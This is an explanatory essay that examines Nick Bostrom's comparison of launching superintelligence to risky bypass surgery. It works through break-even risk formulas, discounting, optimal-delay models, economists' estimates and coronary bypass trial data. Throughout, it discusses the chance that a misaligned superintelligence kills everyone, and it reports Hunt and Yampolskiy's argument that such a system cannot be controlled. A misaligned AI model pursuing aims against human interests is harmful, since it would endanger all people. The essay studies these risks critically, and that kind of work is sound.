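# High-risk medical treatment as an analogy for accepting AI catastrophe risk

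## The comparison between superintelligence and a dangerous operation

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Some researchers believe that launching it could kill everyone, and many of them want the work halted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even a very large risk of this kind may be worth accepting, because the people it threatens are going to die anyway. He compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

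Bostrom wrote partly in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. He answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He made the same point in an interview with Steven Levy of *Wired*, which Futurism reported in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. Levy objected that there is a big difference, because after the catastrophe nobody would be born either. Bostrom said that this had concerned him a great deal, but that his paper is about what would be best for the people now alive.

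The patient in Bostrom's example has advanced coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart. Without an operation, the patient might expect to live several more months, with a small but rising chance of a fatal cardiac event each day. Bypass surgery, which routes blood around the blockage, carries a much higher chance of death on the day of the operation, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient is therefore choosing between a large immediate risk and small daily risks that accumulate until one proves fatal. The section on surgeons and cancer patients covers what trials of the real operation found.

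According to Bostrom, whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient can tolerate, how much they care about distant years compared with near ones, how much better they would feel if cured, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Each of these factors has a counterpart in AI. The more skilful surgeon corresponds to safety research. If researchers are steadily lowering the chance of catastrophe, that is a reason to wait, but people will die in the meantime.

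The comparison therefore does not justify launching superintelligence immediately, regardless of the danger. Most of Bostrom's paper concerns timing, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly until the capability exists, then pause briefly before deploying it in full. He treats the launch as a single event, like a scheduled operation, but concedes that superintelligence might instead arrive through many small steps. He expects the same trade-offs to hold in that case.

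### The Russian roulette image

Bostrom meant the heart patient analogy to replace the comparison to Russian roulette. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied that comparison to AI at a 2024 media roundtable held by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice* reports that he called it unacceptable for private entities to play "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain". In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him making the comparison again and accusing governments of a total dereliction of duty for allowing the game.

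The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy make a harsher comparison in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They argue that to control a superintelligent system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and check the explanations and predictions, and that people could do none of this reliably for something much cleverer than themselves. They conclude that the control problem has no solution for AI that can improve itself. In their view, the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and even that amounts to roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". They recommend a pause and add that there is no hurry.

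The two analogies differ most in what happens to someone who declines. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays as healthy as before, so there is no sensible reason to play, whether the odds of death are one in six or one in a thousand. A heart patient who refuses surgery dies of heart disease within the year. The size of the surgical risk matters a good deal to that patient, who has to weigh it against the risk of the disease. Hunt and Yampolskiy's remark that there is no hurry fits the first case. Bostrom replies that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that people in that position cannot wait without harm.

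Bostrom is right that Russell's roulette image leaves those deaths out. But Russell also objects to who holds the revolver. In his version, companies pull the trigger and keep the winnings, while everyone else sits in front of the barrel and cannot decline. Bostrom's substitute drops this feature without arguing against it, since his patient decides whether to have their own heart operated on.

Comparing superintelligence to an operation instead of Russian roulette also doesn't settle how high the risk is. Five loaded chambers out of six would mean a risk of about 83 per cent. Under Bostrom's simplest calculation, even that gamble would be worth taking, because it lengthens expected life at any risk below 97 per cent. Hunt and Yampolskiy therefore disagree with Bostrom about more than the odds. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's view that decisions about such risks must consider humanity's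 whole future, perhaps billions of years of it, whereas Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today.

### The terms of the argument

Life expectancy is the average number of years that the members of a group have left to live. Bostrom uses 40 years for the world's present population. He gets this figure by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, then rounding.

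Mortality hazard is the rate at which people die per year. In a town of 1,000 where 25 people die in a year, the hazard is 25/1,000, or 0.025. If the hazard never changes, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, which here is 40 years. A constant hazard is a simplification, because in real populations it climbs steeply with age. For life after a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that people no longer age and that their hazard stays at the level of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent a year. Most deaths among young adults today have external causes. At a hazard of 0.07 per cent, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

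A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by its quality, so ten years at half of full quality count as five. Bostrom uses these weights because superintelligence might improve life as well as prolong it. In his simplest model, he tries valuing a year after the launch at one, two, and ten times as much as a year now.

The catastrophe probability, which Bostrom writes as P(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. If it is 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the launch kills nobody. In a footnote, Bostrom also allows a looser reading, in which P(doom) is the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, a launch certain to kill exactly one person in five would also have a P(doom) of 20 per cent. Someone who doesn't know who would die faces the same personal risk in both cases, but only in the second is four-fifths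 of humanity certain to survive.

Bostrom distinguishes the tolerable chance of extinction from the tolerable chance that superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims at odds with human interests. Because misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive, the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher. On his assumptions, he thinks it could plausibly reach 100 per cent.

The last question is whose lives to count. The person-affecting view, as Bostrom uses the term, counts only what happens to people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, described a case in which everyone on earth becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily to the end. Almost nothing is wrong with this on a strict person-affecting view, which considers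 only the welfare of those now alive, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation.

Bostrom is known largely for work that takes the impersonal view. In his 2003 article *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that even very long delays to technology could in theory be worth it if they lowered the risk of extinction. In the 2026 paper, he adopts the person-affecting view throughout and leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he admits in the LessWrong version might never get done. The person-affecting view suits the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon and patient deciding on a bypass do not normally consider the patient's unconceived great-grandchildren.

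### The four premises

With the numbers removed, the argument comes to this:

1. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die within decades.
2. Superintelligence that goes well would greatly lengthen and improve those lives.
3. A patient so placed may reasonably accept a large risk of death.
4. What is acceptable for one patient is acceptable for humanity.

If all four hold, humanity may reasonably accept a large catastrophe probability. They are claims of very different kinds, and they need different evidence.

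The first is a forecast about individuals, and nearly everything in human history supports it. A child born this year may have eight or nine decades left, so the word applies only loosely to them. Bostrom also grants that effective anti-ageing medicine could come without superintelligence, in which case the best launch date might be considerably later. It is harder to say whether humanity as a whole has a fatal disease when individuals die one at a time and new generations grow up after them. That question is the subject of "Whether humanity has a terminal condition".

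The second premise describes the cure. Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring treatments for all diseases and therapies that restore the old to youthful vigour. He calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because it assumes no progress against accidents or infections among the young and leaves out stranger possibilities, such as copying minds into computers. The tolerable risk depends heavily on how many years people gain, and it is much lower when he assumes a gain of only 20 years. His confidence varies slightly between versions. In the working paper it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon; on LessWrong it "becomes plausible". The second wording is easier to defend, since no one has yet received the treatment. "What must be known before a dangerous treatment is given" compares the premise with the evidence required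 in medicine.

The third premise is about medicine. "How the break-even risk is calculated" derives the risk at which accepting and refusing a treatment have equal expected value. "What risk of death surgeons and cancer patients accept" and "How drug regulators and patients weigh a risk of death" compare that calculation with practice. A patient who may reasonably accept an operation may, as a rule, also reasonably refuse it, so the premise permits accepting the risk but doesn't require it. This matters little when each patient chooses alone, but it matters more when a single operation would be performed on many people and only some of them would accept it.

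The fourth premise is a reconstruction that Bostrom does not state, and he says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His models assume that somebody can set the launch date, though he points out that no such control exists. In the preface on LessWrong, he adds that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require including other important factors. When commenters there pressed him, he said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible and complex view. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the analogy leaves out the patient's own preferences and gives the decision to a utilitarian planner. Bostrom disagreed, saying that the patient presumably decides and that one can study the trade-offs without first settling who ought to choose.

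That is a fair defence of the paper as an exercise, but it also shows what the comparison lacks as advice. The first three premises show at most that a person might reasonably want the launch for their own sake. Companies and governments do not launch superintelligence for one person at a time, yet Bostrom concludes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing it. Anyone who uses the analogy to decide what society should do is relying on the fourth premise, even if they don't say so.

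The comparison could fail in two ways. First, a patient who signs a consent form accepts a risk to one body, and it is unclear who could accept a risk for eight billion people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, an omission discussed in "Whose consent would be needed". Second, when an operation goes wrong, the patient's family and the hospital survive, and the surgeons may do better with the next case. In the scenario that Bostrom's catastrophe probability refers to, a failed launch kills everyone, so no one can try again. "One patient's death and the death of everyone" examines whether that difference breaks the analogy, and "What the comparison supports" draws the conclusion from all four premises.

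## How the break-even risk is calculated

The break-even risk of an operation is the risk of death at which having it and refusing it give the same life expectancy. For example, a patient might have two years to live without surgery and twenty if it succeeds. At a 50 per cent risk of dying during surgery, having the operation gives an average of ten years, which is more than the two years without it. At 90 per cent, it gives an average of two years, so life expectancy alone favours neither choice. The break-even risk is one minus the ratio of the years without surgery to the years after a successful operation. Here it is 1 − 2/20, or 90 per cent.

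Bostrom applies this rule to a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. With 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it, a launch with catastrophe probability x raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

Only the ratio of the two lifespans matters. A patient with one year left who could gain 35 would have the same threshold.

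The break-even test is easy to pass, even for a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone the same day. At a risk of 96 per cent, the launch offers a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years, or 56 years on average, which is 16 more than it needs to break even. Someone could accept every number in the calculation and still deny that a patient should maximise the average.

The general form uses the mortality hazard before the launch (m0) and after a successful one (m1), with weights for the quality of life before (q0) and after (q1). At a constant hazard m, life expectancy is 1/m, so the launch pays if (1 − x)·q1/m1 exceeds q0/m0. Rearranged, the condition is

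x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0).

Bostrom's threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 99.7 per cent if it is ten times as good. Quality makes little difference here because the gain in length alone already puts the threshold close to 100 per cent. It matters far more when the gain in length is small. If superintelligence raises life expectancy by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the threshold is 33 per cent at equal quality, 67 per cent if life is twice as good and 93 per cent if it is ten times as good.

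The 1,400-year life expectancy assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy young adult. The ends of Bostrom's range for that rate give life expectancies of 2,000 and 1,250 years, and thresholds of 98.0 and 96.8 per cent, so the exact rate within the range hardly matters. It matters more whether the rate stays that low for many centuries, because at a constant death rate with a mean lifespan of 1,400 years, half the population is still alive after about 970. If wars, accidents and later technologies together added a half per cent chance of death each year, life expectancy after the launch would drop to 175 years and the threshold to 77 per cent.

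The 40 years are also an average. A child and a pensioner have different thresholds, a conflict discussed in "Whose consent would be needed".

### Discounting and the diminishing value of years

The simple rule gives a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and a discount rate measures how much less. Bostrom points out that the rate should not include the chance of dying before then, because the model already counts deaths. That leaves pure time preference, which means caring less about later years just because they are later.

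Discounting at a rate ρ has the same effect as adding ρ to the death rate, so the value of a life at hazard m falls from 1/m to 1/(m + ρ). At 3 per cent a year, life without superintelligence is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. Discounting therefore cuts the ratio of the second value to the first from 35 to 1.8, and the break-even risk falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, about 44 per cent.

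A second adjustment allows for the possibility that each added year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He models this reluctance with a standard function from economics, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which a life of x years has the value x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). The curvature γ is zero for someone who values every year equally and is higher for someone more reluctant to gamble. Bostrom takes 0.26 as his middle value, from studies in health economics that put γ between about 0.15 and 0.35. With this curvature, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much, and the break-even risk falls from 97 to 93 per cent. With the 3 per cent discount rate as well, the break-even risk is about 35 per cent.

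The thresholds below are arithmetic from Bostrom's formulas and assumptions, not figures that he prints.

| Yearly discount rate | Break-even risk, every year valued equally | Break-even risk, curvature 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% |

The break-even risk depends mostly on the discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a person of thirty would value a year of life at seventy at less than a third of a year now. Anyone who finds that too impatient can use a lower rate, which gives a higher break-even risk.

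The curvature looks too gentle. A person with γ = 0.26 would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying today to double their remaining years, which is close to the coin toss that Bostrom expects most people to refuse. If someone would accept at most a 20 per cent risk for a doubling, the same kind of function gives a break-even risk of 68 per cent for the jump from 40 to 1,400 years, or 17 per cent with the 3 per cent discount rate. The estimate of γ also comes from health economics research on lives of ordinary length, so extending the curve to 1,400 years is a guess.

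Discounting and curvature both lower the break-even risk more when the cure adds fewer years of life. If the gain is only 20 years, discounting at 3 per cent lowers the threshold from 33 to 15 per cent, and adding the curvature of 0.26 lowers it to 11 per cent. The same method can therefore give a tolerable risk of 97 per cent or 11 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

### When waiting makes the launch safer

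Bostrom's waiting model adds a third option, which is to postpone the operation until surgeons improve. The catastrophe probability starts at p0 and falls by a fraction g each year as safety research advances. To treat the decline as continuous, he sets r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p0·e^(−rt). Meanwhile people die at the hazard m0. The expected remaining years from launching at time t are

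E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term counts the years that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at time t by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected years peak where the slope of E is zero, at

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is one or less, the best time is now.

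Under the formula, the time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The starting risk affects how long that takes but not the break-even risk itself. At that level, the benefit of waiting one more year equals the loss. The benefit is the fall in the probability of catastrophe. The loss is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have worked, minus a small allowance for the year lived in the meantime.

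Take a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent of itself each year. Then r = −ln(0.95) = 0.0513, and

t* = (1/0.0513) × ln[0.5 × 0.0763/0.0243] ≈ 8.8 years.

By then the risk has fallen to about 32 per cent, and expected remaining life is about 774 years. The next table, also calculated from Bostrom's formula, compares that date with others.

| Delay | Risk at launch | Share of today's people alive at launch | Expected remaining years |
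|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 8.8 years | 32% | 80% | 774 |
| 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 |
| 45 years | 5% | 32% | 459 |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 |

Waiting 45 years for a 5 per cent risk would be bad for people now alive, since two-thirds of them would be dead by then. But their life expectancy falls slowly after its peak. A delay of 20 years leaves it about 8 per cent below the maximum, still slightly better than launching today, and cuts the launch risk from 32 to 18 per cent. A planner who gave even modest weight to anything besides the life expectancy of present people would therefore have reason to wait longer than 8.8 years.

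The threshold for launching depends heavily on how quickly safety improves. It is 97 per cent only if waiting does not lower the risk, in which case the formula reduces to the go/no-go rule. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent. At 10 per cent a year it is 19 per cent, and at 50 per cent a year it is about 3 per cent.

Bostrom's table of delays shows the longest waits at middling speeds. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, the model launches at once if safety improves by 1 per cent a year, waits 9.4 years at 10 per cent, and waits about one year at 99 per cent. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and fast progress finishes the job quickly. (One entry is wrong. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same as the neighbouring entry, while the formula gives about 31.)

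Discounting usually lengthens the wait. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the launch in the worked example comes after about 15 years instead of 8.8, at a risk of 23 per cent. Discounting shortens the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person wants that better life sooner.

In this model, even an extremely good outcome does not justify an extremely high risk. If future years are not discounted, the launch threshold approaches m0/(m0 + r) as life after the launch becomes better without limit. In the worked example this limit is 33 per cent, only slightly above the 32 per cent for an ordinary good life. A patient who could expect a wonderful life after surgery still has good reason to wait for a safer operation, because dying in surgery would mean losing that life.

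Bostrom cites a 2021 timing model by Binder, which weighs the one-off risk of the launch against the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity first. If the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, the best launch risk has the same form as in Bostrom's model, δ/(δ + r), where δ is now the yearly background risk of extinction and r is the yearly rate of safety improvement. With δ at 0.1 per cent and r at 10 per cent, humanity should launch at a risk of about 1 per cent. Replacing δ with a personal death rate of 2.5 per cent raises the answer to 19 per cent. The two models use the same mathematics, but Binder's counts human extinction as the danger of delay, while Bostrom's counts individual deaths.

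Bostrom sets the personal death rate, m0, at 1/40 to give a life expectancy of 40 years, which is all the go/no-go rule needs. In the waiting model, however, the same figure means that 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of eight billion people. The model overstates the immediate deaths from waiting about threefold, because a constant death rate moves deaths forward from old age to the present. If the rate stayed at 0.8 per cent, the best launch date in the worked example would be about 28 years away, at a risk of 12 per cent. But today's population will age and its death rate will rise, so the best date lies somewhere between 8.8 and 28 years away. Treatment is therefore less urgent than the model implies, although the patient still dies without it.

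In this model, the recommended delay gets shorter each year, even if the people alive then still have 40 years left on average, because the risk falls during the wait. In the worked example, one year of waiting reduces the risk from 50 to 47.5 per cent and the recommended further delay from 8.8 years to 7.8. After 8.8 years, no further delay is recommended, so the launch is not postponed for ever.

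People's behavior could still cause endless delay. Decision-makers who fear immediate dangers much more than distant ones might keep moving the date, like Bostrom's example of a swimmer who means to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Delay could also continue without any one person being inconsistent if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group may have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

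### A pause after the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, so Bostrom's later models divide the wait into two phases. In the first, researchers work on safety before the system exists. In the second, the system exists but its developers delay deploying it at scale. He expects safety to improve fastest just after the second phase begins, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work.

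Bostrom's scenarios assume that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then 25 per cent for one year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. In one scenario, five years of work at 5 per cent a year come before these stages. Using the 3 per cent discount rate and the curvature of 0.26, Bostrom finds that the best pause is zero if the initial risk is 1 per cent, 3.6 months if it is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and five years if it is 95 per cent.

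In the 50 per cent case, the five preparatory years reduce the risk to about 39 per cent, and the 16-month pause after the system is completed reduces it to about 20 per cent. The drop of almost half during the pause is an assumption. Bostrom gives reasons to expect such rapid progress but no measurement of its size.

The pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because those are the points in the schedule at which he assumes that progress slows. The planner launches when further waiting reduces the risk more slowly, even if the remaining risk is high. An uncomfortable consequence, which also holds in the simpler waiting model, is that disappointing news about safety can bring the launch forward. Suppose that safety research stalls permanently four years into the worked example, with the risk at about 41 per cent. The planner should then launch at once instead of waiting for the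 risk to fall to 32 per cent, because the threshold with no further progress is 97 per cent. A surgeon might recognise the reasoning, since there is no point in postponing an operation that will never get safer.

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the first phase. If the system would otherwise arrive in 20 years, with safety improving by 5 per cent a year until then and an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best choice in his model is to build it immediately and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. His assumed rates imply a launch risk of about 26 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent on the default schedule. The haste in "swift to harbor" can therefore more than double the risk of killing everyone, while bringing the launch forward by almost 20 years.

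That recommendation depends on the model's assumption that the burst of safety progress is just as strong whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare or none. If the pause is productive because earlier work gives researchers methods to try on the finished system, skipping that work would do more harm than the model implies.

The length of the best pause also depends on the death rate during it. If the system is available today with a 95 per cent risk, the best pause is 6.3 years in Bostrom's least favourable scenario. If medicine without superintelligence had already cut mortality to one death per 1,400 people a year, the best pause would be 24.7 years, or 41.2 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. If near-superintelligent systems instead made the world more dangerous and doubled mortality, the best pause would be five years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality would more likely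 be for the worse, since new treatments take years to pass through trials and reach most of the world. In another version of the model, the date depends on the results of safety tests. What such tests could establish is covered in "What must be known before a dangerous treatment is given".

### Economists' estimates of the tolerable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. He first supposed that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. He stressed that the 1 per cent figure was made up for illustration.

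His rule compares the value of a year of life with the benefits of growth. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because they value life more relative to further consumption. Under his rule, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk, which here is 10% divided by 1%, or ten.

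How soon society stops running the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones calls this parameter γ. Bostrom uses the same symbol for the curvature applied to extra years of life, so a value of 2 in Jones's model does not contradict 0.26 in Bostrom's. At γ = 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it stops after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4 per cent, and at γ = 3 after 2.4 years with a risk of 2 per cent. If the yearly risk doubles to 2 per cent, the AI is not worth using at all, even at γ = 1.

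Jones then considered a single launch with a one-off risk, which is closer to Bostrom's operation. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality either stays the same or halves.

| Largest risk worth taking, from Jones | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 4.9% | 1.9% |
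| Infinite consumption, mortality unchanged | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Unlimited wealth adds one or two percentage points to the tolerable risk, while halving mortality adds about 24. At these values of γ, there is a limit to how much pleasure people can get from consumption, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it. This limit does not apply to the benefit of longer life because, in Jones's phrase, mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

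The higher figures come almost entirely from the rule that Bostrom uses. Jones discounts at an effective 1 per cent a year, so halving mortality from 1 per cent to 0.5 lowers the combined rate of discounting and mortality from 2 per cent to 1.5. That alone gives a break-even risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 per cent, and extra consumption accounts for the rest. Apart from discounting, Jones does not assume that additional years have diminishing value. With Bostrom's curvature of 0.26, the 25 per cent would be about 19.

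Jones's planner, unlike Bostrom's, also counts people not yet born. This makes the planner more cautious when AI brings only wealth. With less discounting of the future, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same reduction in discounting raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. The 91 per cent figure depends on a constant birth rate, under which lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

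These are all now-or-never figures, like Bostrom's 97 per cent. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his calculation applies once it no longer can. He also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. "One patient's death and the death of everyone" examines this equivalence.

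Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. They assume that AI has taken over the main economic decisions and could cause extinction immediately or later. With the level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If nothing could bring that chance to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology. Abundance can outweigh the danger only if the benefit from consumption has no upper limit, and even then the planner would give up a great deal for safety.

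Their caution fits the upper rows of Jones's table, where AI makes people richer but not longer-lived. Bostrom's tolerance for risk fits the lower rows, where mortality falls, though he assumes a far larger fall than Jones does. On Jones's figures for γ of 2 or 3, a person who expected superintelligence to bring vast wealth but leave ageing unchanged would have reason to refuse a launch with a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

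## What risk of death surgeons and cancer patients accept

The break-even rule gives the highest risk a person could take without lowering their life expectancy. The risks accepted in medicine are mostly far below it. Bostrom's own example is bypass surgery, and about 2 per cent of patients now die around the time of the operation. In early cancer trials, fewer than 1 per cent of patients die from the drugs, although many have less than a year to live when they join. Donor stem-cell transplants for leukaemia are more often fatal, and the case for them depends heavily on which patients receive them.

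### Bypass surgery

Head, Kieser and colleagues (2013), in *Coronary artery bypass grafting*, trace modern bypass surgery to 1964. By 1976 more than 300,000 people had undergone it. Most had less chest pain afterwards, but in some large early series up to 10 per cent of patients died from the surgery. Nobody had yet shown that survivors generally lived longer than they would have on medicines.

*Effect of coronary artery bypass graft surgery on survival* (Yusuf, Zucker and colleagues, 1994) pooled the individual records of all 2,649 patients in seven randomised trials, which enrolled patients between 1972 and 1984. Half were assigned to immediate surgery, and half to medicines, with surgery later if they needed it. All had stable heart disease, with either a past heart attack or chest pain too mild to require surgery for the pain alone.

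About 3 per cent of the patients who had the operation died within 30 days. But after five years, 10.2 per cent of the surgical group had died, compared with 15.8 per cent of the group on medicines. Surgery must have prevented eight or nine later deaths per hundred patients to make up for the early deaths and produce this difference. After ten years the figures were 26.4 and 30.5 per cent, a smaller gap.

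The benefit went mainly to patients with the most dangerous blockages. *ACC/AHA Guidelines for Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Eagle, Guyton and colleagues, 1999), from the two main American heart associations, breaks down the pooled results by the arteries affected. A blockage in the left main artery is especially serious because that artery supplies most of the heart's main pumping chamber.

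| Diseased arteries | Dead after five years, surgery | Dead after five years, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Two | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Three | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Left main | 15.8% | 36.5% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Yusuf and colleagues also combined several risk factors into a score. Over ten years, surgery extended life by an average of 8.8 months for high-risk patients and 5 months for moderate-risk patients. Low-risk patients lost about a month, though that estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a small gain. Their disease was unlikely to kill them, so surgery could prevent few deaths.

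None of these groups resembles the patient in Bostrom's example, who has several months to live without surgery. Nearly two-thirds of the left main patients treated with medicines were alive after five years. The trial participants were also unusually young for heart patients, with a mean age of 50.8, and 98.8 per cent were men, according to the companion paper by Yusuf, Zucker and Chalmers (1994), *Ten-year results of the randomized control trials*. The trials are good evidence that a dangerous operation can lengthen life, but they measured that benefit in people who could expect to live for years without it.

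The operation has since become safer. *Adverse events in coronary artery bypass graft (CABG) trials* (Nalysnyk, Fahrbach and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 176 studies and found that 1.7 per cent of patients died in hospital and 2.1 per cent within 30 days. *Impact of Post-Operative Infection after CABG on Long-Term Survival* reports Swedish registry figures for 37,520 first operations between 2006 and 2017. Of those patients, 2.8 per cent died within six months, so the share who died from the operation itself must have been lower.

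A patient's risk may be well above or below these averages. Eagle and colleagues found that the risk was greatest in urgent operations, in old age and after previous bypass surgery. Risk also depends on the surgeon. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) used more than 1.5 million American patient records to compare operations on a beating heart with the usual method, in which a pump takes over the circulation. Experienced surgeons who worked without the pump had significantly lower death rates around the time of surgery, though long-term survival was much the same.

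### When the early deaths are repaid

A survival curve shows the share of a group still alive over time. For patients who have surgery, the curve drops steeply at first because some die during or soon after the operation. If the surgery works, their curve then falls more slowly than the curve for patients on medicines, and at some point the two cross.

In *Coronary-Artery Bypass Surgery in Patients with Ischemic Cardiomyopathy* (2016), Velazquez, Lee and colleagues followed 1,212 people with narrowed coronary arteries and severely weakened hearts, assigning 610 to surgery plus medicines and 602 to medicines alone. The risk of death in the first 30 days was three times as high in the surgical group, at 3.6 per cent according to the medical news site MDedge. Survival did not become higher in that group until about two years after the start.

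The advantage then grew slowly. After a median follow-up of 56 months, the researchers still found no significant difference in deaths from all causes. After a median of 9.8 years, they found a significant difference, with 58.9 per cent of the surgical group dead and 66.1 per cent of the other group. Median survival was 7.7 years with surgery and 6.3 without. A patient who cared only about the next two years would have had good reason to refuse the operation, even though it increased median survival by more than a year.

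In the older trials, the two curves converged after 10 to 12 years. Eagle and colleagues explain that the grafts and the patients' own arteries had deteriorated, and that many people in the medicines group had also had surgery by then. In the later trial by Velazquez and colleagues, the curves did not converge. Surgeons were by then using an artery from the chest wall for at least one graft in most patients, and these grafts stay open longer than the leg veins used earlier. The lasting benefit therefore depended on details of technique whose effects nobody could have judged in the first weeks after an operation.

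### How far the accepted risk falls below break-even

The break-even risks below are rough estimates for real patients, calculated from the survival figures in these trials. The trial researchers do not give these estimates themselves.

Eagle and colleagues put the average gain in the seven pooled trials at 4.3 months over ten years. Ignoring what happened after the tenth year, surgery would have stopped lengthening life if operative mortality had reached about 7 per cent. The actual figure was 3 per cent, which left a fairly thin margin. If these patients had faced the 10 per cent mortality of the worst early series, the operation would have shortened their lives on average.

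Sicker patients had a much higher break-even risk. It was between 20 and 25 per cent for the people with weakened hearts in the trial by Velazquez and colleagues, assuming death rates after the operation stayed constant. For left main disease, Eagle and colleagues give a median survival of 13.3 years with surgery and 6.6 without, which implies a break-even risk of slightly over 50 per cent.

Yet the heart-failure trial admitted only surgeons who could document an operative mortality of 5 per cent or lower in similar patients. A surgeon who lost 15 per cent of patients would still have passed the break-even test by lengthening lives on average compared with medicines alone. The organisers excluded such surgeons because better ones were available, and a committee monitored deaths and complications throughout enrolment.

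Bypass surgery, as surgeons perform it, is a precedent for accepting a small risk to remove a larger one, after surgeons have worked to make the small risk as low as they can, rather than for accepting a risk close to break-even. Patients might still accept a higher risk, since agreeing to a 2 per cent risk doesn't show whether they would have refused 20 per cent.

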